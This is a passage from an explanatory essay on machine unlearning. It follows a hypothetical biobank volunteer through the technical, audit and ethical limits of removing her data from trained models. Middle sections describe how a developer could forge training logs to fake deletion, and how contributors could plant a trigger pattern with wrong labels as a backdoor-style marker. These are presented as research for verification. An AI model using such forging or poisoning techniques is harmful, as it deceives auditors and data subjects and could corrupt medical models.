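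Withdrawals can also reveal information about other people who have already left. Suppose the first version of a model revealed that Ruth carried a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease, and several of her relatives withdrew when they found out. The university could retrain without Ruth's data, but the new model would also lack her relatives' data because of what the old model had revealed about her. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) examines deletion requests that depend on earlier results in this way, and concludes that developers must protect the privacy of existing records to protect the deleted ones.

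Cohen and colleagues propose a new standard for deletion, under which someone who sees the original model and then makes deletion requests should learn nothing about the remaining people beyond what the original model and the deleted records already reveal. A follow-up, *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026), argues that unlearning keeps a result up to date but doesn't itself protect privacy. It would require that results after a withdrawal follow the same distribution as if the person had never taken part, and that the whole series of results, from before and after, be differentially private.

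For sums, histograms and some kinds of clustering, a developer can protect privacy and handle deletions properly with roughly the same error as protecting privacy alone would require. For counting how many different values a dataset contains, combining the two can reduce accuracy, because the algorithm can't make smaller errors on easy data as one that only protects privacy can. All of these tasks are far simpler than training a neural network, where adding noise to every release could substantially reduce accuracy.

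The university may have a good reason to make Ruth wait for a yearly update, because acting on every withdrawal immediately could expose information about the volunteers who stayed. This reason would be weaker if the university had taken no other steps to protect them.

### Separate modules for separate owners

FlexOlmo, the language model that Shi and colleagues built at the Allen Institute for AI, makes removal simple for organisations that contribute data. It consists of a shared part and several modules, one for each organisation, and works as follows:

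1. The developer trains a public model on web text and gives every organisation a copy.
2. Each organisation freezes the public model's weights and trains an extra module alongside them on its own data. It sends back the module and keeps the data.
3. The developer joins the modules together. A small component called a router decides which of them should handle each word or part of a word.
4. If an organisation withdraws, the developer leaves out its module and the matching entry in the router. The rest of the model works without further training.

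Shi and colleagues tested this with the public model and seven modules trained on collections such as news, academic papers and Reddit posts, which stood in for separate organisations' data. The combined model scored an average of 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for an earlier public model. When they removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks.

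A smaller test with three added modules compared FlexOlmo with a model trained on the combined data. FlexOlmo did slightly better when both used the same amount of computing, scoring 47.8 against 46.3. The other model scored 51.5 when it used twice as much computing and was trained on all the data. Being able to remove a module therefore involves a fairly modest loss in performance.

Ruth would benefit less than her research centre, which could withdraw its module, trained on all its volunteers' data, at any time. If only Ruth withdrew, the centre would have to retrain the module without her data. That should take much less computation than retraining the entire model, since each organisation in the test trained on 50 billion tokens and the public model on a trillion. Giving each of the 40,001 volunteers a separate module would be impractical, and one scan would be far too little data to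 train one. People whose posts are in the public web text have no module to remove.

As an optional final step, the developer can fine-tune the router for all the modules together, using public text that resembles each organisation's data. This may also leave a trace of an organisation that later withdraws, because the router's entries for the others would still reflect adjustments made while its module was there. The developer could avoid this by skipping the step or repeating it after a withdrawal.

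A module in use can reveal the data it was trained on. Shi and colleagues tried to recover 10,000 documents from the maths collection by giving the model the opening words of each. They recovered 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% from a public model that had not been trained on the collection. They recommend differential privacy for organisations with sensitive data, which would include a biobank.

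Shi and colleagues also posted FlexOlmo's weights online. The developer can leave a module out of its own version, but everyone who has downloaded the model still has that module.

### Copies and downstream models

The university has the same problem with the Alzheimer's model. Suppose it does everything the removal view asks, retrains without Ruth and puts the new weights online. The hospital's version still comes from the old weights. If B is the hospital's own training procedure and H its patients' scans, the hospital's model is

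B(A(D), H)

To remove Ruth's influence, somebody has to replace it with

B(A(D without F), H)

The university must therefore finish first, and the hospital must repeat its own training on the new weights. To do that, it needs to have kept the patients' scans or collected suitable new ones. The hospital can't skip this by using SISA on its own data, because Ruth's influence was already in the weights it started from.

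A downstream model may not contain any of the original weights. An insurer could run 100,000 scans through the Alzheimer's model, record the estimates and train a new model to imitate them. Ruth's scan would slightly affect those estimates, and through them the insurer's model. To remove that influence, the insurer would have to collect new estimates from the university's retrained model and train its own model again. The insurer might not know that the university had retrained.

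The university posted the file for anyone to download, so it can only publish a new version and ask people to switch to it. Output suppression doesn't solve this either. Bogen and colleagues point out that it can't control what people do with a model's outputs once they have them.

Publishing a new version could expose information about Ruth's data, because anyone who kept the old file could compare the two models, much as someone with both exact averages could work out her test score. Random differences between training runs would make the comparison harder, but if the university announced that it had removed one volunteer, people would know that any real difference came from her data. Removing several people at once would be safer, even if Ruth had to wait a little longer. Anyone who keeps using the old file will still be using a model influenced by her scan.

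## Can anyone check that data has been removed?

Suppose the university writes to tell Ruth that it has deleted her scan, retrained the Alzheimer's model without it and posted the new weights online. She might want evidence about any of four things:

- **The stored record.** Everyone who held her scan should have deleted it. The university can search its own computers, and an auditor can search whatever the university opens up, but Ruth can only ask.
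- **The training run.** The university should have left her scan out when it trained the new model. An auditor could study the university's records of the training or repeat part of it. Ruth can't do this without seeing other volunteers' scans, so she would need a proof that doesn't reveal them.
- **The weights.** The new file should no longer carry her influence. Anyone can download this file, but many companies let no outsider inspect theirs.
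- **The outputs.** The model's answers should show no sign of training on her scan. Ruth can test this herself if she has a copy of the scan and can use the model.

Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the others. For example, the university could retrain the model without her scan while a former student still had a copy on a laptop.

### Deletion by contract at UK Biobank

In 2026, UK Biobank had great difficulty finding out who still held its participants' data, even though the stored record should be the easiest to check, because a file is either on a disk or it isn't.

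UK Biobank let about 1,500 institutions download data before it moved research to its cloud platform in 2024. Its contract requires them to delete the data when a project ends. In June 2026 UK Biobank's Oversight Committee reported that about 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted it. Some may have deleted everything and forgotten to reply. A confirmation doesn't prove deletion either, because UK Biobank monitored compliance through the institutions' own annual reports.

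A few researchers also accidentally uploaded participants' data when publishing the code behind their results, which journals often require. After The Guardian reported on this in March 2026, Collins told participants that UK Biobank had first found such data in 2022 and now searched code-sharing sites automatically every day. The data contained no names, but The Guardian matched it to health details one volunteer had supplied, confirming that she was among the participants. Removing an upload also doesn't delete any copies that other people have already made.

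On 14 April an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering participants' data on Xianyu, a Chinese resale site owned by Alibaba. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings. Most offered help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone can download, but three appeared to offer participants' records, one for all 500,000 people. Alibaba removed the listings, and Collins told participants that UK Biobank understood no sales had taken place. UK Biobank's existing controls for detecting exposed data had not picked up the listings, and a risk expert advising the Committee thought that UK Biobank might not have found out without the tip-off.

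Two of the hospitals involved said that people who weren't registered on their projects had used colleagues' accounts to export the data. The platform blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers export their results, and nobody checked whether a results file contained participants' records. The Committee warned that it had relied heavily on what the institutions told it and had little opportunity to verify it. In one case, a seller's screenshot showed identifiers from one hospital's project, but the dataset that the hospital then obtained from the seller came from a different project. UK Biobank had no clear explanation for this.

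By 22 May, 158 participants had confirmed they were withdrawing, and most chose the "no further use" option. UK Biobank can destroy its own records of these people, but it can't tell them whether 700 other institutions have done the same.

BioNews reports that UK Biobank has pledged to adopt all nine of the Committee's recommendations. One is to audit whether institutions have deleted the data they downloaded, concentrating on the riskiest cases. The contract already allowed these audits. Another is to check every file that leaves the platform, by hand at first and later with software. UK Biobank estimates that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. These measures should find many forgotten copies and prevent new ones, but no audit can prove that none remain, because an auditor who searches every computer in a hospital could still miss a copy on a memory stick.

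The Committee also saw "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them, and it asked for a faster review of this risk. Such a model would be harder to police than a table, because a file of weights has no column of identifiers like those that let UK Biobank trace the leaked tables to particular projects.

### Why weights can't prove deletion

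Suppose the university gave an auditor full access to its new weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the auditor still could not confirm from the weights that a record had been removed, because training with the record and training without it can lead to the same weights.

Different scans can change a model in the same way because each training round uses an average. For example, if a batch has two scans and the model has a single weight, Ruth's scan might have a gradient of 4 and another volunteer's a gradient of 2, which gives an average of 3. Two other volunteers' scans, with gradients of 5 and 1, also average 3 and would move the weight by the same amount. Someone who saw only the weight could not tell which pair the university had used.

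A real model has millions of weights, and a substitute batch would have to match on all of them. Thudi and colleagues prove that close matches become easier to find as batches get larger, because the averages of large random batches from the same population are all similar. They tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For a round that had used a particular image, they drew many random batches without it and kept the one that came closest to the real result. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the real and substitute weights was about 0.000001.

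The same trick also works against a training log, which records the batch used in each round and the weights after it. An auditor can repeat any round and check whether the weights match, allowing for small differences in how computers round numbers. A dishonest university could take its genuine log, replace the batches that contained Ruth's scan and present the result as proof that it had never used her data. It would need to forge only 50 of the 62,500 rounds. An auditor who repeated 1,000 rounds chosen at random would have about a 55% chance of picking at least one forged round.

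Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim a developer can support is that it ran a particular procedure, designed so that outsiders can check it. They also argue that unlearning shouldn't be defined by how close the weights come to those of a retrained model, since a developer could meet that definition without changing anything. They are right about the evidence, but it doesn't follow that Ruth's scan had no influence, because the university used the scan to produce the model, even if it could have produced the same model without it.

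Weights can still prove that removal has failed, if a tester manages to get Ruth's scan back out of them.

### Catching a forged log

Later work suggests that an auditor could catch the forgeries that existing methods produce. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much the weights vary when someone honestly repeats the same training step. Forged batches left errors often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who tolerated no more than the honest variation would reject them.

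Suliman and colleagues also describe a stricter proposal from a team led by Baluta, which would accept no error because a computer should give the same answer each time it repeats a calculation. Existing forgeries can't pass that test, but an auditor needs the original hardware and software to apply it, and these may no longer be available.

A perfect forgery may be possible in theory. Suliman and colleagues show that endless combinations of numbers could produce the same gradient in simple networks, but most aren't valid records. For example, an image might need a pixel darker than black. The researchers suspect that finding a valid combination would take an impractical amount of computing, but they have not proved it.

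A full audit also requires a complete log, with the model's weights saved after every round of training. If the Alzheimer's model has 10 million weights of four bytes each, saving them after each of the 62,500 rounds would take about 2.5 terabytes, which a university could afford to store. For a model with 70 billion weights, a single copy takes at least 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, so keeping one for every round would be very expensive.

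A forged log would be more useful to a company that denied ever having used someone's data than to a developer that claimed to have retrained its model. If the university posted the old weights again, anyone who had kept a copy could see that the file had not changed.

### Membership inference

Ruth could test the model's answers instead. Training lowers a model's error on the records it was trained on, so the model often does slightly better on those than on similar new ones. Membership inference uses such differences to estimate whether a particular record was in the training data. A tester could run Ruth's scan through the new model and compare the model's error on it with its errors on scans the university definitely used and scans it definitely didn't.

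Suppose a test flags 5% of the records that are in the training data and 1% of those that aren't. Before the test, Ruth thinks it equally likely that the university did and did not remove her scan. Imagine 1,000 people in her position, half of whom are still included. The test flags 25 of the 500 who are included and 5 of the 500 who aren't. The other 970 get a clean result, and the share of them who are still included is

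475 / (475 + 495) ≈ 49%

Her clean result lowers the probability that her scan is still in the training data from 50% to 49%, so she has learned almost nothing.

She would learn more from a flag, since 25 of the 30 people flagged, or 83%, are still included. But what she should conclude also depends on how much she trusted the university beforehand. If she had thought there was only a 10% chance that it had kept her scan, a flag would raise that to about 36%. That would be a good reason to ask questions, but not enough to fairly accuse the university of lying.

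People who contributed many records can learn more. Suppose Ruth had written 100 posts on the depression forum, and the same test flagged none of them. With independent results, this would happen 37% of the time if the company had removed her posts and 0.6% of the time if it hadn't. The chance that her posts were still included would fall from 50% to under 2%. Posts by one person about one illness aren't fully independent, so the evidence would be weaker than this, but still far better than a test of one scan.

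Researchers often use membership inference to judge their own unlearning methods. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) do so in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*. Their method stores a separate entry for each person outside the main model, deletes the entry on request and then adjusts the model. They present their results as experimental evidence, not a guarantee that all the information has gone. They also cite critics who found that such tests can give an incomplete picture of privacy when the tester doesn't adapt the attack to the unlearning method. A developer that chose a weak test would pass it even if its method hadn't worked.

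Contributors can make removal easier to check by planting a marker in their data. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe several ways to do this in the survey *Machine Unlearning: Taxonomy, Metrics, Applications, Challenges, and Prospects*. In one, a contributor adds a faint pattern to her images and gives them all the same wrong label, so that the model learns to associate the pattern with that label. If the pattern still triggers the label after the developer claims to have removed her images, the developer probably hasn't removed them.

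This has to happen before training and without the developer's knowledge, because a developer that found the marker could remove only the marker. Ruth couldn't have altered her scan, since the centre made it, and she shouldn't have anyway, because teaching a medical model something false could harm patients. An invented word in a forum post would do less damage.

### Proofs about the training process

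Since neither the weights nor the answers can prove removal, researchers have looked for ways to prove what happened during training.

The simplest is a data commitment. The university uses a standard formula to turn each scan into a short code, called a hash. Changing the scan changes the code, and nobody can feasibly find a different scan with the same code. The university then combines the codes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single code represents the whole collection. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains how this structure, a Merkle tree, lets a developer prove that an item is in the collection without showing the rest. To prove this for one of 40,001 scans, the university would need to reveal only about 16 other codes.

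If the university publishes the final code before training, it can't change the list later without someone noticing. But the code doesn't prove that the training program used only what was on the list. It also covers only exact copies. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) warns that a slightly altered text produces a completely different hash, so a copy of Ruth's post with one comma missing would look like a new item.

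*Training Witnesses* (2026) connects the list to the training. Its design records every training step, using short codes instead of full copies of the data and weights, and attests each step cryptographically so that outsiders can challenge particular steps. A signature on such a log proves who made the log and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the entries were true, so somebody still has to repeat enough steps to make cheating risky.

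A cryptographic proof could make this repetition unnecessary. It allows a developer to convince others that it carried out a calculation correctly, and a zero-knowledge proof does so without revealing the data. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, apply this to withdrawal:

1. The developer publishes codes for the model, the list of training records and a second list of deleted records.
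2. It proves that an agreed training procedure, run on the listed records, produced this model.
3. When Ruth withdraws, it moves her record to the deleted list, updates the model by an agreed method and proves that it did both.
4. It proves to her that her record is on the deleted list and that the two lists have nothing in common. Every later update needs a similar proof, so the developer can't quietly put the record back.

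Ruth would have to trust only the cryptography and the software that checks it, not the university's account of the calculation. She or an auditor would also have to check every later update. But the system can't stop the university from adding her scan again under a new code number. Eisenhofer and colleagues don't address that problem, because an honest volunteer might have a very similar record. The proof also doesn't show that the university has destroyed its old model.

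The proof also shows only that the developer ran the agreed method. One method Eisenhofer and colleagues tested subtracts a person's logged contributions from the weights, which doesn't remove all her influence. A developer could therefore give Ruth a valid proof even though her data still influenced the model.

Their experiments were very small. Proving the training of a network with four hidden neurons on 100 records took 24 minutes. For a simpler kind of model, 554 records with six numbers each took almost 14 minutes, and the time rose in proportion to the amount of data. At that rate, proving training on the centre's 40,001 scans, with two million numbers each, would take the same server more than 600 years.

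Forgery is a problem here too. If the developer chooses the batches, it can retrain on the remaining records in an order that imitates the deleted ones, and the proof will still be valid. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two known versions of this attack.

*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) produces proofs with much less computation by avoiding retraining. It is designed for models that customers have adapted on their own devices. To remove data, the company tells each device which weights to set to zero. The device adjusts the remaining weights to limit the damage, then proves, without revealing its version of the model, that it followed the instructions. Producing the proof took about two hours for an image model.

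The university could use something similar to check that the hospital had edited its version of the model, without seeing any patients' data. This would help with downstream models, but only if the hospital cooperated. Ruth would still have to trust the university's choice of weights, and the edit only approximates retraining.

None of this is yet ready for the largest models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, describes the work as early prototypes and says that proofs of training are substantially harder than proofs that a model gave a particular answer. In October, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) still called efficient auditing of this kind for language models "largely open". It offers a way to prove how well a particular set of weights performs on chosen data while keeping the weights secret. A company could use this to give Ruth an honest membership test on a private model, but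 a clean result would be just as weak as evidence of removal as one from any other membership test.

Secure hardware is another option. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of which program ran. This is faster than a cryptographic proof, but Ruth would have to trust the manufacturer. Eisenhofer and colleagues also list drawbacks such as limited memory, difficulties with the graphics chips used for training, and attacks that extract secrets from the sealed area.

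### Promises to musicians

Some AI music companies already promise musicians that a song can always be removed later, according to Houghton's *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (2026). Chris Castle of MusicTechPolicy, who campaigns for artists' rights, calls the promise practically fiction. In August 2026 he launched a website that collects research on unlearning so that musicians can check such claims.

A company can keep this promise if it is willing to retrain its model without the song. But Houghton names no companies, so it is unclear whether any of them retrain, use an approximate method or just block certain outputs.

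A musician can test a music generator more easily than Ruth can test the Alzheimer's model, because the musician can ask for something close to her song and listen to the result. If she hears her own melody, she has good evidence that the company hasn't removed the song. But a filter could be blocking the melody when she doesn't hear it, so even a company that had paid to retrain the model without her song would have trouble convincing her.

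## What developers owe when removal is incomplete

Suppose the university retrains the Alzheimer's model without Ruth's scan, but unidentified people have already downloaded the old weights. Ruth asks the university to get those copies back. Its lawyer replies that the university can't owe her something nobody can do.

### Duties that nobody can meet

The lawyer is relying on the principle that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it, which philosophers call "ought implies can." A doctor on a plane, for example, has no duty to treat a patient on the ground. By the same reasoning, any claim Ruth had to a recall ended when the university could no longer carry one out.

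Taken alone, the principle seems to reward carelessness, because a developer that posted its weights online and kept no record of its training data would owe contributors less than one that had planned for withdrawals. But someone who borrows a bicycle and throws it into the sea still owes the owner something, even though he can no longer return it.

Defenders of the principle have a good answer, which is that the borrower broke his duty when he threw the bicycle away and now has a different duty he can meet, to pay for it. It is no use telling him to return the bicycle now, but he could have chosen not to throw it away. Likewise, a developer's most important duties come before training and release, when it can still choose a design that allows removal.

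Other philosophers reject the principle altogether. Lisa Tessman, for example, argues in *Moral Failure* that people can have duties they are unable to fulfil (discussed in Kittay 2016, *Two Dogmas of Moral Theory?*). Many people who aren't philosophers seem to agree. John Turri and Wesley Buckwalter found that people routinely attribute duties to those who can't fulfil them, according to the University of Waterloo's *People attribute moral obligation and blame, regardless of ability*. In one experiment, they asked participants about a lifeguard and two drowning swimmers who were too far apart for him to save both. A developer should therefore expect many contributors to feel that it still owes them something, though these results don't show that such duties exist.

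Both sides can agree about a developer that caused its own inability to remove the data, but it is harder to say what a developer owes if it had a good reason for what it did. Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. The hiker is right to do so, yet many people think he should pay for the furniture, or at least apologise and explain. A hospital that keeps using the old model for six months because patients depend on it is in a similar position. The hospital may be right to wait even if Ruth has a claim against it, but it would still owe her an explanation.

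The cabin owner lost his furniture, whereas Ruth may have lost nothing that anyone can measure. Her case leaves something closer to what philosophers call a moral remainder. *Rectification and remainders* (1998), an encyclopedia article, gives guilt as an example and explains that remainders show an appreciation that "not everything has been made right". A university can't feel guilt, but its staff can tell Ruth plainly what they failed to do instead of marking her request as completed.

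Supporters of the future-use view would object that this assumes Ruth had a claim on the model. If she didn't, the university hasn't failed her, and an apology would wrongly suggest that it had. This is a good objection to apologies and payments. But the university should still tell her what happened to the model, because otherwise she can't judge whether its reasons for keeping it are good.

Developers may also say that removal is impossible when they mean that it is expensive. The university can't recall anonymous downloads, but it can retrain its own model if it is willing to pay. Its reply to Ruth should distinguish what it can't do from what it considers too expensive.

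### Seven duties and the views that support them

Developers can work out much of what they owe without settling that dispute. All four views support some of the duties below, though often for different reasons.

| Duty | Future-use view | Removal view | Protection view | Fair-terms view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the limits before collecting data | Yes | Yes, but stating them doesn't excuse keeping her influence | Yes, including the risk of memorisation | Yes, or the limits don't bind her |
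| Record which data trained which models | Enough to exclude her later | Yes, including downstream models | Yes, to know which models to test | Enough to keep any promises |
| Delete the record and exclude it from later training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless she agreed otherwise |
| Suppress outputs about her | Not required | Until a new model is ready | Yes | If promised |
| Replace affected models by a stated date | Not required | Yes | Only if a model can expose her | If promised |
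| Pass the withdrawal to recipients | To those with her record | To those with her record or the model | To those whose copy can expose her | As promised |
| Report what the developer did and did not do | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A statement of limits can mislead people by promising too much, as some biobanks' consent documents do. A developer could also use the prospect of removal as an excuse to collect more data. Hine, Novelli and colleagues (2024) warn in *Supporting Trustworthy AI Through Machine Unlearning* against giving AI providers "carte blanche" to train on any data on the grounds that they might remove it later. A developer should therefore promise removal only if it has tried its method on a similar model and knows what the method costs.

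Keeping records is easy for a biobank, which gives each volunteer a code number, but much harder for a company that trains on web text. Gray and Smith summarise a discussion in which experts pointed out that such data may not be organised by person, and that people write the same address in many different ways. A developer can train a program to search for one person's information, but running such searches for everyone could be too expensive. The developer can at least keep a list of the websites and datasets it used for each model, so that it knows where to look.

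Some tests for memorisation need the record itself, so the university should run them before releasing the model and keep only the results. It can then delete a record promptly when someone withdraws consent.

Suppressing outputs and replacing the model work best together. Hutson and colleagues recommend combining filters for everyday use with more thorough removal for legally significant requests, partly because thorough removal gives the developer a record it can defend in an audit. Gray and Smith report that most developers in 2025 used only suppression.

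A developer that promises to leave Ruth's data out of its next model needs to give her a definite date for replacing the current one, because the next routine retraining may be a long way off. One expert at Gray and Smith's meeting thought companies might release new models less often as their products matured, or update an old model instead of starting again. Companies may also hesitate to remove large amounts of data at once, since this can make a model worse at other things.

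The higher the risk, the sooner the date should be. Hutson and colleagues argue that the remedy should be proportionate to the harm or unlawful use. If tests find no sign that the model memorised Ruth's scan, removing its small influence could reasonably wait for a yearly update. If someone extracted her scan, the university should take the model off its website that day, even if it has no replacement yet.

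The university can tell people about a withdrawal only if it knows who has the model. It could require people to register before downloading the weights and to agree to switch to new versions. Some would ignore the agreement, but the university could at least write to them.

The last duty is to report back. Hine and colleagues want people to be able to find request forms without searching many web pages, pay no exorbitant fee, and get a reply that isn't too technical. A good report would also cite the evidence for each statement, such as a training log that an auditor has checked.

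### Waiting before releasing the weights

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could first give contributors time to withdraw. For example, a university that trains an Alzheimer's model on volunteers' data could keep the weights on its own computers for six months and tell the volunteers what the model does and who will be able to use it. It would then retrain the model once, without the data of anyone who had withdrawn, and publish only the new weights. Withdrawals during those six months could still take full effect because the university would have the only copy of the original weights.

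Developers have offered shorter opt-out windows before training. According to Hine and colleagues, Stability AI announced in December 2022 that artists would have "around a couple of weeks" to opt out before it trained the next version of Stable Diffusion. Two weeks is very little time for artists to hear about the offer and find their work in the training data. A biobank has its volunteers' addresses, so it could run a much fairer process by writing to them directly.

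Even a long window would miss most withdrawals. If 4,000 volunteers withdrew at a steady rate over ten years, only about 200 would withdraw in any six months. The letter might prompt some people to decide earlier, but others would change their minds only after a data leak or a news story about insurers. Volunteers who joined as children might not be old enough to decide until many years later.

Patients would also have to wait for the model, but the university could partly make up for this by letting hospitals send scans to its computers during the window. If that worked well, the university might decide never to publish the weights. Other researchers would then find it harder to examine or improve the model, but the university could replace it whenever people withdrew. On the removal view, being able to replace the model is a strong reason to keep the weights private. On the protection view,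 this ability matters less if the model has passed good tests, though a delay would also allow time to run them.

### Payment and shared benefits

If a developer can't fully remove a person's data from a trained model, it could offer them money. One expert at Gray and Smith's meeting suggested considering payment or credit for people's data as an alternative to unlearning.

Compensation works best for losses that can be measured in money. A 2023 data breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe exposed sensitive information about nearly 7 million people, according to *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings* (Smalley, 2026). *Claimants of 23andMe Data Breach to Get $46.75M in Settlement Deal* (Hemenway, 2026) reports a $46.75 million settlement for victims. Split equally among everyone affected, that would be about $7 each, though not everyone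 will claim. The money could help someone who had paid for fraud protection, but it can't make her genetic data secret again.

Ruth may have no such loss. If the university earned £1 million by licensing the Alzheimer's model and divided it equally among the volunteers, she would get about £25. She might think this fair if she objected only to other people profiting from her scan, but it would not address an objection to an insurer using the model.

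Payment can't replace consent, because consent includes the power to refuse. If developers could use anyone's data and pay afterwards, people would in effect have to sell to any developer that could pay. The price would also be low, since one person's data usually adds little to a model. The Havasupai settlement included money, but the university's governing board also returned the tribe's blood samples, which money could not have replaced.

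Money offered in advance is different, because Ruth can turn it down. A biobank could pay more to volunteers who agree to a cut-off date for withdrawal, and supporters of the fair-terms view might accept this. The extra payment should be modest, or people who badly need the money will accept a limit that others would refuse.

Sharing benefits with everyone may suit biobanks better than small payments. *The research relationship* reports that UK Biobank's volunteers joined mainly to help other people and wanted evidence that the project was useful to society. The university could let public hospitals use the model for free, publish what it had learned about Alzheimer's disease and spend part of any profit on dementia care. These are good ways to thank the volunteers who stay, and Ruth might be glad of them too, but they don't fulfil her request to leave.

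### Individual choices and collective oversight

Dynamic consent would let Ruth change her choices over time, usually through a website that can also ask her about new projects. She might allow university research but refuse any model that a company will sell. This works well before training, when the centre can leave her scan out of the training data, but changing a setting after training does not alter the model's weights.

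Many volunteers may not want to make these choices. *The research relationship* reports on 12 focus groups held with 94 UK Biobank participants between November 2022 and August 2023. UK Biobank wanted to use tissue that hospitals had kept after procedures such as biopsies. The regulator thought this might require further consent, partly because the original form didn't mention tissue and about half the participants in an earlier survey hadn't realised that their medical records might include it.

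Focus group participants generally saw no need for UK Biobank to ask for consent again. They thought decisions about research were the biobank's responsibility, and one said of approving controversial studies, "leave it up to them, it's their job". Some worried that people who were asked too often would agree without thinking or drop out because of the inconvenience. The researchers concluded that participants want a biobank they can trust more than they want extra control, so dynamic consent would not solve the main problem.

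This evidence is useful but limited. People who come to a focus group are probably more enthusiastic than most UK Biobank participants, and anyone who had already left was unlikely to be there. Two of the researchers worked for UK Biobank, and three others were serving or had served on its ethics advisory committee. The discussions were about medical records and tissue, not models that people can copy.

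The participants' trust also depended on UK Biobank's conduct. They valued ethics committees and said that reminders of their right to withdraw made them more confident about staying. One explained that they hadn't noticed any scandal. Later, in 2026, sellers offered UK Biobank data online and more than 150 people withdrew.

If participants leave research decisions to a biobank, it has a greater duty to make those decisions well and to tell people about them. A committee that included volunteers could help by deciding whether insurers may use the Alzheimer's model, how often the university must retrain it and whether patients' needs justify a delay. It could also stop a whole project, which Ruth can't do by withdrawing one scan.

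However, a committee can outvote Ruth, so it can't replace her right to leave. The centre could let the committee make most decisions and offer a website with more detailed choices to anyone who wants them. People like those in the focus groups wouldn't have to use it.

### When another organisation takes over

Ruth's centre could promise all of this and then merge with another organisation or run out of money. Two recent bankruptcies show what can happen to promises about data.

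23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Smalley reports that the TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit set up by 23andMe's founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, bought its customers' genetic data and saliva. In October 2026, the holding company that had been 23andMe agreed to pay California $6 million over the 2023 data breach. Under the settlement, which still needed court approval, customers keep the right to have their data deleted and their samples destroyed. *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (California Attorney General, 2026) also stresses the right to request deletion.

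The promise to delete stored material therefore still applied under the new owner. It would not be enough for a customer whose genome had already been used to train a model, because deleting her data and destroying her saliva would not change the model.

In the other case, the models themselves were for sale. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wanted to sell its assets free of other people's claims and interests as far as bankruptcy law allowed. A buyer might argue that these claims and interests include any right users had to limit the use of their chats.

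Users had reason to think their chats were private. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a court filing in which the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office quoted a chatbot promising not to share anything without the user's permission. The office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and thought it suggested that the company could sell at least some users' chats.

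Two days after Character.AI's bankruptcy filing, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for protections, including that any buyer honour users' opt-outs (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). They also worried that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on children's use (Illinois Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*). But the template contract the company published for buyers in November included none of the states' nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

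By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the proposed sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) objects that the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and could resell it. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the states also asked the judge to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* that the court had ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman, whose review covers AI-related assets as well as chats.

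Character.ai announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its platform, including its AI models and users' information, with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the investment firm Octave Advisors is behind the bidder. The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18 and their associated data. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

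The exclusion protects children's stored chats, but the announcement does not also exclude models trained on them. Jones notes that Character.AI says it uses people's chats for training. The buyer could therefore receive a model trained on a child's chats without receiving the chats themselves. This could make removal harder, because the buyer could not tell which chats to test for or leave out when training a new model.

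Training records could help with this. According to Jones's account of the states' filings, Character.AI told the proposed buyer that it had records showing, in material respects, where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. An independent custodian could use such records to supervise retraining without giving the buyer any children's chats. Retraining before the sale would be simpler still, if a company could afford it.

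A new owner should inherit the old one's duties along with its models. On the removal view, Ruth gave the university permission that she could take back, so the university has no permanent right that it could sell. On the future-use view, the buyer must at least leave her data out of later training, which requires the list of people who have withdrawn. Supporters of the fair-terms view would hold the buyer to the promises in the consent form.

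These duties may lower the sale price, which leaves less for the bankrupt company's creditors. That loss matters, because some creditors may be former employees or people the company harmed. But the company could not fairly have offered them more than it was entitled to sell. Ruth's centre could avoid much of the dispute by requiring in its contracts that any later owner of the data or the model honour withdrawals, and by choosing another institution in advance to take over its records.

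### A reply to Ruth

Suppose the centre and the university prepared fairly well. The university tested the model for memorisation before release, kept a record of the scans it used and still has access to the other volunteers' data. Its main mistake was to let people download the weights without registering. Ruth writes to the centre on 2 March, asking to withdraw completely. The centre might reply:

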